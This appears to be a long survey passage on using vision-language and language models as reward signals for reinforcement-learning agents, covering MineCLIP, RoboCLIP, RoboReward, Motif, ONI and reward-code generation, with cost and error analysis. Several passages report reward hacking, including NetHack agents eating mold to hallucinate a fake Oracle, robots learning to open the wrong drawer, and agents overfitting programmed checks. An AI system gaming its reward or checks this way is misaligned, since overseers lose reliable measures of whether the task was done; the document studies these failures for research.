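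The robot learned to kneel only when the reward came from the largest of four CLIP models. The success rate with the other three was 0%, even though the reward's agreement with human labels had improved steadily with model size. It would therefore have been hard to predict how large a model was needed.

The simulator's appearance also mattered. With its original colours and camera angle, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of trials. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%. Someone may therefore have to adapt the scene to the model, even though the user writes only one sentence.

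### Learning from narrated videos

Cows in Minecraft look little like cows in web photographs, so Fan, Wang and colleagues (*MineDojo*, 2022) trained a model on videos of the game. They collected more than 730,000 YouTube videos, 33 years of footage, in which players talk while they play. From these they took 640,000 16-second clips and paired each with what the player was saying at the time. The resulting model, MineCLIP, needed a lot of data about one game but no manual labeling.

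MineCLIP scores the agent's latest 16 frames against the instruction, so it can reward a movement as well as a final state. Running a model with 150 million parameters at every step is slow, so the researchers stored the image network's output for each frame. Consecutive sets of 16 frames share 15, so only the newest frame has to go through the network.

On eight tasks, agents received MineCLIP's score plus a programmed reward for completing the task. They hunted a cow successfully in 83.5% of episodes, compared with 48.3% for agents with a hand-written dense reward, but sheared a sheep in only 12.1%, compared with 52.3%. Overall, the difference between the two rewards was not statistically significant, but with so few tasks and such uneven results, the test could easily have missed a real difference. With ordinary CLIP in place of MineCLIP, no agent completed any of the tasks.

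Four other tasks, such as digging a hole, had no programmed test, so MineCLIP provided the whole reward. It was also used to judge success, and by this measure agents laid a carpet in 97.6% of episodes. MineCLIP's judgements agreed closely with human ones on 200 recordings per task. However, accuracy on recordings that people have selected does not guarantee accuracy on behaviour an agent has learned by maximising the model's own score.

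Most robots have no such archive of narrated videos. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a video model trained on clips of people doing everyday activities, with no robots in them. The agent receives a reward only at the end of an episode, when RoboCLIP embeds 32 frames of the recording together and multiplies the result by the embedding of the sentence.

A simulated robot arm learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button from sentences such as "robot closing green drawer". It earned more than twice the true reward of agents that used older imitation methods with a single demonstration. The sentence for the door was "robot closing black box", presumably because the simulated door looked like a black box.

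When Sontakke and colleagues replaced the video model with CLIP and scored only the last image, the reward was no longer useful. They think this is because a single image contains no information about motion. On harder tasks, such as opening a faucet, an arm trained with RoboCLIP's reward sometimes learned to approach the object but not to complete the task, and it needed a demonstration as well. They also used the true reward to choose the best version of each agent, which would not be possible on a task that has no true reward.

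*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a trade-off that MineCLIP and RoboCLIP illustrate. Training a model for one domain is often expensive, but without that training, a model's similarity scores are noisy and depend heavily on how the task is worded.

### Why false positives do more harm

A false positive is rewarding behaviour that does not carry out the instruction, and a false negative is failing to reward behaviour that does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied both in three difficult games: Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter (a two-dimensional version of Minecraft) and a grid world. They trained CLIP and a similar video model on expert play, then used the models to reward agents for following a written walkthrough. For comparison, other agents received a language-free novelty reward for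 reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows the scores, where higher is better.

| Additional reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Grid world | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity of recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current frame, corrected, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
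| Recent changes, corrected, plus novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Without the correction, the similarity rewards were worse than no additional reward in all three games. To find out which errors were responsible, the researchers deliberately added errors to a perfect reward. In one version, they removed the reward from some correct states. In the other, they kept every correct reward but added a small reward of 0.1, given only once, at wrong locations on the map. These false positives lowered the final scores more than the missing rewards did.

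A false negative leaves the agent without help at that point, as a sparse reward would. A false positive rewards it for going to the wrong place, and it has to come back before it can make progress. Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which they treat the reward as an estimate of how much an agent can still earn. Underestimates leave the upper bound on the agent's losses unchanged, but overestimates can raise it.

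They then tested what causes false positives by changing matched recordings and instructions so that they no longer matched. They negated the instruction, reversed the recording, swapped the order of two actions or left out the second action. The changed pairs still received high scores. A robot told to turn off a machine and then repair it could therefore earn a high reward for repairing it first, while it is still running. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents even earned rewards when they fell off cliffs. Spatial relations are another weakness, and Rocamonde and colleagues list limited spatial reasoning among the causes of failure in their own experiments.

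The correction in the last two rows of the table pays a reward only once, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also pays less for instructions that the model detects too often:

R = max(1 − f, 0) above the threshold, and 0 below it,

where f is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which the score exceeded the threshold. If the model detects "climb the ladder" on 40% of steps, the reward for that instruction is only 0.6. Together with the novelty reward, this produced the best scores in Montezuma's Revenge. But it was hardly better than novelty alone in the grid world, and much worse in Crafter. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose tasks with very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

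### Asking which image is better

By 2024, models such as GPT-4V and Gemini could answer questions about images, so a program could ask one to score an image between 0 and 1. Raw scores can be noisy and inconsistent, so in *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead asked which of two images was closer to the goal. When they did ask for scores on a drawer-opening task, most were 0, and a reward network trained on them appears to have learned to predict 0 everywhere. A comparison can still be informative when both attempts have failed, because one may have come closer.

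Their method first prompts the model to describe both images and how they differ with respect to the goal. A second prompt includes this description, and the model chooses the image that better meets the goal or answers −1 if there is no clear difference, in which case the program discards the pair. A small network then learns a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, as Christiano and colleagues had done with human choices. This network scores every step of training, so the large model makes only 500 to 20,000 comparisons per task.

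In seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and straightening a rope, RL-VLM-F did better than raw scores, CLIP and the text version of RoboCLIP on every task where they were tested. On six of the seven, it did at least as well as a method that used the true reward to make the same kind of comparisons. The model was more often correct when the two images showed very different amounts of progress.

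The researchers made the problem easier for the model in some ways. In the three robot-arm tasks, they made the arm invisible in the images, moved the camera and started the gripper close to the object. For sweeping a cube into a hole, the goal they gave the model was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". This wording is much closer to a reward function than what a person would normally say.

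### General reward models for robots

Researchers have since trained models to score many kinds of robots on many tasks. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites at least five papers from March to July 2026 on rewards or progress estimates for robots. Researchers still use the older similarity rewards for comparison, as in *MVR* (2026).

A general reward model needs examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from these demonstrations without recording new video. They paired a video with a different instruction, sometimes one that was nearly right, or cut the video off before the robot had finished. They trained their models to give each of 45,000 episodes a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means the robot completed the task.

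RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model came first and its 8-billion-parameter model came fourth in a test of 22 models on 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores. A real robot succeeded more often when trained with the larger model's scores than with scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than with human scores. In a separate simulation, robots trained with more accurate reward models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and success.

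RoboReward scores whole episodes. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models that score individual frames, which gives the robot feedback while it is still working. They used videos from 24 sources: 20 datasets of real robots, two of human hands and two from simulators. To avoid human labelling, they took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This assumes that a robot halfway through a video has done half the task, which is often wrong if it pauses or has to try again.

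Three versions of Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, were trained. One estimates progress, another decides whether the task is complete, and the third compares two frames. Training raised the share of progress estimates within 0.2 of the label from 42.0% to 50.6%. It made almost no difference to judgements of whether a task was complete, which were correct about 69% of the time before and after.

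A progress estimate takes about 0.36 seconds on one graphics processor, so the researchers requested one every ten steps and reused it in between. A training run of 768,000 steps needs about 76,800 estimates, which take nearly eight hours if the processor handles them one at a time. The version that compares frames takes about 7 seconds per estimate because it also writes out its reasoning, so the same number of estimates would take more than six days.

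In simulation, a robot policy trained by imitation succeeded 55.6% of the time. Further training with the progress estimates raised its success rate to 58.9%, while training with the simulator's true reward raised it to 60.7%. Training with RoboReward instead lowered it to 53.4%, perhaps because that model was designed to score whole episodes. Training with *Robometer* (2026), another general reward model, raised it to 57.4%. These differences are small, and the researchers trained only one policy with each reward, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

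The results on real robots were clearer, though the robots did not learn by trial and error. Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them and retrained the policy to imitate the best ones. The table shows the percentage of 60 trials that succeeded.

| Task | Original policy | Scores from untrained Qwen3-VL | Scores from Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
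| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open a drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

"Untrained" here means without the additional robot training. Both models helped greatly with the tissue, but only the specialised one improved all four tasks.

### Errors that remain

False positives are still a serious problem for models without such specialised training. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model rewarded a simulated robot for assembling a nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

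The wording of an instruction can also change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, scored 2,390 robot recordings under several wordings of each instruction. One model gave the same recording a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, GPT-5.1 rated 30.0% of recordings as a failure under one wording and a success under another. The figure was 16.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 8.6% and 11.4% for the two versions of RoboReward. RoboReward had an advantage, because the test recordings came from the same collections as its training data. Newer general models may do better.

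Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a more serious problem with specialised models: training with them can make a robot act on the wrong object more often. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The original policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials. In 14.1%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With RoboReward, the increases were 5.9 and 11.6 points. Training with the simulator's true measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

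The same thing happened on a real robot arm. In 120 trials with policies trained on Robometer's scores, the success rate was 17.5%, up from 10.8% before training, but 24.2% of trials ended with the wrong drawer open, up from 8.3%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would miss the increase in wrong-drawer trials and conclude that the reward was working.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that penalises large changes to the original policy. The best policy multiplies the original frequency of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, 15% open the wrong drawer and 65% achieve almost nothing. If the first two outcomes score 0.5, the third scores 0.1 and β is 0.5, successes rise to 31% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, both replacing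 attempts that achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they score somewhat lower than successes, as long as their score is well above the average.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this because most failures are easy to recognise. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. RoboReward did no better in training, even though its training data included videos paired with nearly correct instructions.

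In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues used their explanation to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more mistakes with Robometer. The robot's rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

They also found a way to prevent the problem without labels. A program redraws each recording so that every object the instruction does not name stays in its starting position, and Robometer scores the new version. Opening the upper drawer earns nothing, because the drawer never moves in the redrawn images. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, so it is harder to use when a robot learns in a real kitchen.

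## 2023–2026: a language model as judge, and the cost of its queries

A model that compares images with sentences can recognise an open drawer, but it can't tell whether an agent bargained stubbornly or fairly, because a picture doesn't show that. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to judge such behaviour from a written account. The user supplies a few examples or a short description instead of hundreds of labels. Each judgement requires a query to the language model, so much of the later work aims to get a usable reward from fewer queries.

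### A prompt in four parts

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (*Reward Design with Language Models*, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 as the reward function for agents that play bargaining games. In one game, an agent called Alice negotiates with a partner called Bob. To reward Alice for being stubborn, the program joins four pieces of text into one prompt. The first describes the game. The second comes from the user and contains three earlier negotiations, each labelled "yes" or "no" for whether Alice was stubborn, with a short explanation. The third is a transcript of the negotiation Alice has just finished, and the fourth is the question of whether she was stubborn in it.

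Two hand-written parsers connect the language model to the learning algorithm. The parser f converts an episode τ into the transcript, and the parser g converts the model's reply into a number. If + means joining text, the reward is

R(τ) = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + f(τ) + ρ₄)),

where g returns 1 if the reply contains "Yes" and 0 if it contains "No". On the rare occasions when the reply contained neither, the program skipped the episode.

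The user can change the objective without programming, by rewriting only ρ₂, but a new environment requires a new parser f. This parser is easy to write for a game, where every move is already a symbol, whereas a household robot would first have to recognise the cup and the bathroom.

### Three games

The first of the three tests was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The agent learned to respond on behalf of users with different standards, such as rejecting any share below 30% or any unequal split.

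The second test used four matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a matrix game, two players each choose an action, and the two choices determine what each receives. For these games, the prompt named a well-known objective, such as equality or the greatest total welfare, but gave no examples. In the third test, the negotiation, Alice and Bob had up to 100 turns to divide books, hats and balls, which they valued differently.

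The researchers programmed a true reward for each objective and used it only for checking. Labelling accuracy is the share of judgements during training that agreed with the true reward, and agent accuracy is how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfied it. For comparison, they trained a small network on the same examples using ordinary supervised learning. The matrix games had no examples, so in those they compared GPT-3 with and without a stated objective.

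| Game | Labelling, comparison | Labelling, GPT-3 | Agent, comparison | Agent, GPT-3 | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The negotiation result is the most impressive because, with three examples, the agents came within four points of those trained on the true reward. The supervised network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3's accuracy. Its weak result with three examples is unsurprising because it had to learn what "stubborn" means from them alone, while GPT-3 had already been trained on text that used the word in many contexts.

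With ten examples of the ultimatum game, the network and GPT-3 did about equally well. GPT-3 did better when the user gave one example and an explanation. Without the explanation, labelling accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and agent accuracy by about 29. Explanations also mattered in the negotiation, where changing or omitting them lowered labelling accuracy from 0.97 to 0.79. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", lowered it only to 0.91.

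GPT-3 may have partly memorized the answers to the matrix games. Stating the objective raised its labelling accuracy by 48 points when the games had their usual layout, but by only 36 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled which actions led to which rewards.

Labelling accuracy can be a poor guide to how well an agent will learn. The supervised network judged one style, "versatile", about as accurately as GPT-3 did, but only because it answered "no" 96% of the time and most negotiations were not versatile. The resulting rewards were too sparse, and the agents trained on them did much worse. Replacing GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2 lowered labelling accuracy by 15 points but agent accuracy by 49.

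The styles were also easy to define. "Competitive" meant that Alice got more points than Bob, and "versatile" meant that she never made the same proposal twice. A programmer could check either in a few lines of code, so these results don't show that the model can judge a style that is hard to define.

A pilot study with ten people came closer to addressing that question. Each person chose a style, and some made up their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious". They then picked three negotiations from a list of ten and explained whether each one fitted the style. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with "yes" and "no" swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the first agent 3.72 on average for matching their style and the second 1.56. The difference is large, but the second agent had learned to do the opposite of what the person wanted, so an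 agent with no particular style would have been a harder comparison.

### What the queries cost

Kwon and colleagues could not afford to query GPT-3 freely. For the ultimatum game, they collected its answers for 50 proposals in advance and reused them as rewards over 10,000 training steps. They also saved its answers for the matrix games. Only the negotiation agents received new judgements during training, and they trained on just 250 sets of items.

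Let N be the number of judgements, p the price of each, t the time each takes and k the number of calls that can run at once. Then

cost = N × p,  delay = N × t / k.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) puts a GPT-4 call at $0.01 to $0.10 and 1 to 10 seconds. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures only illustrate the scale. The table applies them to a training run of 500,000 steps with 20 calls at once, assuming 100-step episodes.

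| What the model judges | Judgements | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 500,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 | 7 hours to 3 days |
| Every episode | 5,000 | $50 to $500 | 4 to 42 minutes |
| A saved set of 1,000 situations | 1,000 | $10 to $100 | 1 to 8 minutes |

Judging every step would take 6 to 58 days if calls were made one at a time. Researchers usually repeat a training run several times to check that the result was not luck. Five runs would multiply the figures in the first two rows by five but would not increase those for the saved set.

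Su and colleagues say that having a language model judge every step or every episode is prohibitive. But judging every episode is practical if the agent needs only a few thousand. Its greater drawback is that the reward is sparse, because the agent gets only one number for up to 100 moves.

Running an open model on rented hardware is much cheaper. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) got about 810,000 judgements in 19 to 20 hours from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on one graphics processor. At that rate, 500,000 judgements would take about 12 hours and cost about $120, at the $10 per processor-hour that Leng and colleagues assumed for FLORA in 2026. This makes it practical to judge every step of a short run.

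One agent trained for 2 billion steps, and a language model running on one processor would need about five and a half years to judge them all. Lower prices do not solve this problem for fast simulators, where an agent can take thousands of steps in the time a language model needs for one answer.

### Saving answers

If the same question comes up again, the program can reuse the first answer. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) relies on this in a method called ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs"). A language model suggests sensible goals for the agent's current situation, with no instruction from a user, and the agent earns a reward for achieving one of them.

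In Crafter, the prompt lists the verbs the player can use and describes what is in view, such as water, grass and a cow. The model, OpenAI's Codex, replies with goals such as "drink water". After each action, a program describes what the agent did, and a small language model converts this description and the goals into embeddings. If the description is similar enough to the closest goal, the agent receives their cosine similarity as its reward. The agent is rewarded for each goal only once per episode, because without that rule it kept repeating a few easy goals.

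A query took 0.02 seconds, so asking for goals at each of 5 million steps would have taken 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars per run. Du and colleagues saved every reply and reused it in later runs, and by the end of their experiments a new run made almost no queries. This worked because the descriptions listed the kinds of objects in view but not their number or position, so a huge number of different screens had the same description.

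The researchers also tried ELLM in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a room. They asked the language model separately whether each object belonged in each place, so that one answer about a vase and a sink could be reused each time that pair recurred.

In Crafter, an agent trained with ELLM unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents that only looked for novelty and nine for agents trained on the true rewards. In Housekeep, ELLM did better than the novelty methods on three of four tasks. The language model correctly identified at least 87% of the wrong places for an object, but between 50% and 87.5% of the right ones, depending on the task. The robot learned most on the two tasks where the language model was most accurate.

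Reusing saved answers also preserves their mistakes. Codex's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs for mining stone, so the agent never received a reward for making one. About a third of the rewards went to goals that made no sense, such as attacking a plant. A saved answer cannot reflect anything the description leaves out. If a cow is dangerous only when it is close, the description "cow" leads to the same suggestion whether the cow is near or far.

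The simulator supplied these descriptions automatically. To test ELLM without it, Du and colleagues trained a network to describe the agent's actions, using 847 human descriptions and 900 generated ones. ELLM still worked, though less well. It often rewarded the wrong achievement when two descriptions shared words, so an agent that chopped a tree could also be rewarded for chopping grass. The researchers also needed human labels again, this time to describe the behaviour rather than judge it.

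### Distilling the judgements

Saved answers only cover descriptions that have come up before. A distilled reward model, a small network trained on a large model's judgements, can also estimate rewards for new ones. RL-VLM-F used one to score images, and *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used one to score text in NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and a new map each time. The game displays a message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of screens.

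Motif works in three stages. First, Llama 2 70B, an open language model, compares 500,000 pairs of messages from earlier games and chooses the one that shows more progress, or neither. Next, a small network learns a score r for each message from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, the agent trains with the network as its reward, and the large model has no further part. The reward for a message m is

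R(m) = r(m) / n³ if r(m) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise,

where n is how many times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message with a score of 1 earns 1 the first time, 0.125 the second and 0.037 the third, so an agent that opens and closes one door forever would earn about 1.2 in total. Without this division, agents got stuck trying again and again to use objects that the game did not let them use. The division also shrinks the reward for opening a second, different door, because the message is the same.

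An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down to levels where monsters soon killed it, while Motif's agent fought more and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the language model ranks messages about opening doors and finding passages higher, and these events tend to lead to progress later. The reward therefore partly acts like a good shaping function, but the agent receives it directly rather than as a difference of potentials, so it can change which policy is best.

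A user can also direct the agent with a sentence. When the researchers added "Prefer agents that maximize their gold" to the prompt, the agent collected 106% more gold than with a prompt that gave no goal. A preference for combat led to 150% more kills, and a preference for going down the stairs led to 17% more descents. However, the distilled model does not take the instruction as an input, so the language model had to judge all 500,000 pairs again for each new sentence. As a side effect of the combat instruction, the game's request to confirm an attack on the player's own dog was among the messages whose ranking rose most.

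The most striking failure came in a task where the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward and a bonus for success, agents completed the task in about 30% of games, which no earlier method had managed without human demonstrations. But they almost never went below the first level. They waited for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made them hallucinate. They then stayed near another monster until it looked like the Oracle, which counted as success.

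The flaw was in the programmed test for success, not in Motif's reward, but agents trained on the programmed reward alone never discovered it because they didn't survive long enough or learn the skills needed to exploit it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", since each reward was fairly harmless without the other. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, agents went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. A user could hardly have predicted that the wording would determine whether agents exploited the flaw or found the Oracle.

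### Why a distilled reward model goes stale

A distilled reward model has learned only from the situations in its training data. Suppose a language model has judged recordings of a robot that carries the cup around the hallway but never reaches the bathroom. It prefers recordings in which the robot holds the cup to those in which it drops the cup, which is reasonable in a hallway. The distilled model learns to reward holding the cup and penalize letting go. Once the robot is skilled enough to reach the bathroom, this reward discourages it from putting the cup down. The original language model would have judged the new situation correctly, but the program no longer queries it.

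As with other false positives, training leads the agent towards unfamiliar states that the small model scores too high. McKinney and colleagues had found a related problem, in which a reward trained alongside a skilled agent misled a new agent.

Motif reduces the risk by collecting messages from players of many skill levels. The researchers trained agents on the game score for 1 billion steps, recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, and did this ten times. They tested how much this variety mattered by removing pairs from the best games, or from both the best and the worst. Performance hardly changed until only about 100,000 pairs remained. It collapsed when the data shrank to a few tens of thousands of pairs from a narrow range of games. The set became smaller and narrower at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the collapse.

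Zheng and colleagues object that collecting varied recordings requires an agent that already plays fairly well. Motif's recordings came from agents trained on the game score, a dense reward that someone had already programmed. For a task with no such reward, the recordings might contain only failures near the starting point.

### Labelling during training

Zheng and colleagues therefore had the language model judge messages from the agent's own games while it trained. In their system, ONI, the agent plays 480 copies of NetHack at once. The program sends unlabeled messages to Llama 3.1 8B on another machine and continues without waiting for the reply. It sends the newest messages first so that the labels cover the places the agent has just reached.

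Waiting for each reply from the language model would have greatly slowed training. The system did not wait, and it ran at 80% to 95% of its original speed, or about 26,000 steps per second while also training a reward network. The language model labelled at most about 0.04% of the observations.

The researchers tried three ways to turn the labels into a reward. The simplest stores the model's labels in a table and gives a reward of 1 for a helpful message and 0 for an unhelpful or unlabelled one. The second trains a small network on the labels so that it can also classify new messages. The third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does.

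The small network trained on "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. It didn't need the recordings, which take an extra 1 billion steps to make. The table did almost as well, and comparing pairs brought no clear benefit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because all the tasks take place early in the game, when the same messages keep coming up. A network should be more useful where descriptions vary more.

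When the researchers discarded 99% of the labels, leaving about 8,000, the table's performance fell sharply, but the network's stayed about the same. Adding processors to label more messages did not significantly improve performance either. For these tasks, the network needed far fewer than 810,000 judgements, so choosing which messages to judge would probably save more than finding a cheaper model.

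In the version that compares pairs, the researchers tried removing duplicates, so that each of some 70,000 different messages was equally likely to appear in a comparison. The agent then failed to learn. The blank message, by far the most common in the game, now appeared in very few comparisons, and the researchers think its score became unreliable. A reward model has to be accurate about both rare new events and the ordinary moments that fill most of an episode.

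Zheng and colleagues also compared ONI with a fast version of ELLM that needs no language model during training. This version adds up stored embeddings for the words in a message and compares the sum with the goal's. It did nearly as well as ONI on the standard tasks. But when the goal was to collect gold without fighting, or to fight without collecting gold, it produced almost identical agents, because the two instructions use mostly the same words. ONI produced agents that behaved differently under the two goals, as instructed.

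Labelling during training has drawbacks of its own. Another machine must run the language model throughout every training run, and the next agent starts with no labels unless the researchers save the old ones. The reward also changes while the agent learns from it. Early on, most messages have no label, so an action that earns nothing in the first hour may earn a reward of 1 in the second.

### Judges that are cheaper to run

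*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) later compared four ways of getting a reward from a pretrained model. The model gave scores directly, compared pairs to produce preferences that were distilled into a reward model, wrote reward code, or supplied embeddings for a similarity score. The tests covered web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Only the distilled comparisons worked in all four environments. Direct scores were almost as good on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and similarity scores did worst overall. How well reward code worked depended heavily on whether the environment supplied information in a form a program could read.

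The same work also tested having a language model choose the actions itself. GPT-4o, a stronger model than those that supplied the rewards, matched the trained agents on the web tasks but did much worse on the other tasks. When the researchers asked a model which of two observations would follow an action, it often answered incorrectly. A model can recognise progress in a game without knowing which move will produce it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed.

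Recent work has concentrated on the cost of running the judge. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on training search agents, reports using a judge with 117 billion parameters on its own processor. Training took 11.7 hours on five processors with the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four without it. The paper describes this as a 33% increase in time, but processor-hours, which determine the bill, rose by 66%.

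A smaller judge can greatly reduce the computing time needed for training. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a model that learns to check factual claims by asking questions about them. With a judge of 32 billion parameters, a training run took 240 processor-hours. Eight small judges with a combined 3.2 billion parameters reduced this to 48, plus a one-time 24 processor-hours to train the judges. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on the kind of claims used in training. It fell slightly more, by about one point, on two sets of unfamiliar claims, as one would expect from small judges with narrower training.

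In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied distillation to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Programmers usually write a separate check for each task, but a check may reject a valid solution and can stop working when an application changes. SeekJudge first turns every step into a few lines of text. It then searches for the evidence it needs one screenshot at a time, because judges become less accurate when they process many at once.

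The researchers used only about 20 human-labelled recordings to tune the instructions for a set of large models. These models then judged recordings of about 10,900 tasks, and the researchers trained a smaller judge, with 9 billion parameters, on their judgements. On recordings with human verdicts, the small judge reached an F1 score of 74.2, compared with 74.9 for a version that used large models and 82.2 for a human expert. Wan and colleagues report that the small judge costs hundreds of times less than a large commercial model. To reduce the delay, it processes the early steps while the computer is still carrying out the later ones, leaving only the final verdict until the end.

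The researchers then trained agents on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and an operating system. Agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks than agents trained with the programmed checks, averaged over two base models and the three kinds of task. The standard error was 1.15 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents trained with the checks did better on the training tasks. They may have learned to satisfy the details of particular checks, which would not help on new tasks.

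This is good evidence that a distilled judge can replace hand-written checks, though each kind of task had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. The average also includes one case, a base model on the operating-system tasks, in which the agents trained with SeekJudge did worse, at 24.2% against 26.7%. The judge is much less reliable about individual steps than about whole attempts. It found 33% of the steps people had marked as errors, and more than half of the steps it flagged were not errors. Its reward includes an average of these step scores, so an agent can lose reward for correct steps.

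## 2023–2026: language models that write reward code

A language model has to run only while it writes the reward code, whereas a judge model has to process every new attempt an agent makes. A person can also read the code and correct it, which is much harder with a neural network. However, the code can only use quantities that the simulator outputs as numbers, and testing it takes training runs.

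### Language to Rewards: filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 set the numbers in a reward function whose terms engineers had already written. The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

where rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty, and wᵢ is the weight of the term. Suppose the robot's body should be 0.7 metres high and the penalty is simply the size of the gap. With a weight of 1, the term is −0.4 when the body is at 0.3 metres and −0.1 when it is at 0.6.

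The system queries GPT-4 twice. If a user tells a robot dog to stand up on two feet, GPT-4 first fills in a plain-language template describing the pose: the torso points upwards at 90 degrees, its centre is 0.7 metres high, and the front feet are 0.7 metres off the ground. The second query converts this description into function calls that set the targets. When the researchers left out the description, the model made more mistakes. For a drawer-opening task, it often rewarded the open drawer but omitted the reward for moving the hand towards the handle.

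A planner then repeatedly searches for the best next movements, as in LOReL. Because there is no training run, the user sees the result immediately and can correct it. One user who asked the robot dog for a moonwalk had to explain that it should walk backwards while its feet swing as if going forwards.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks with a simulated robot dog and a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand. It reliably completed 90% of them, compared with 50% for a system whose language model wrote programs that called ready-made skills. A real arm picked up an apple and a Rubik's cube in seven of ten attempts each, and opened a drawer in eight of ten. The planner sometimes produced movements too fast for real hardware, so the researchers added a reward term that favours steady ones.

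Engineers still had to write a template for each type of robot, along with all the reward terms. Yu and colleagues note that the fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible. For example, its rewards can't change during a task.

### Text2Reward: writing the whole program

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the entire reward function. The prompt contains the instruction and a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes that list the robot's parts, the objects and their properties. If the program crashes in a quick test, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again. This lowered the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero.

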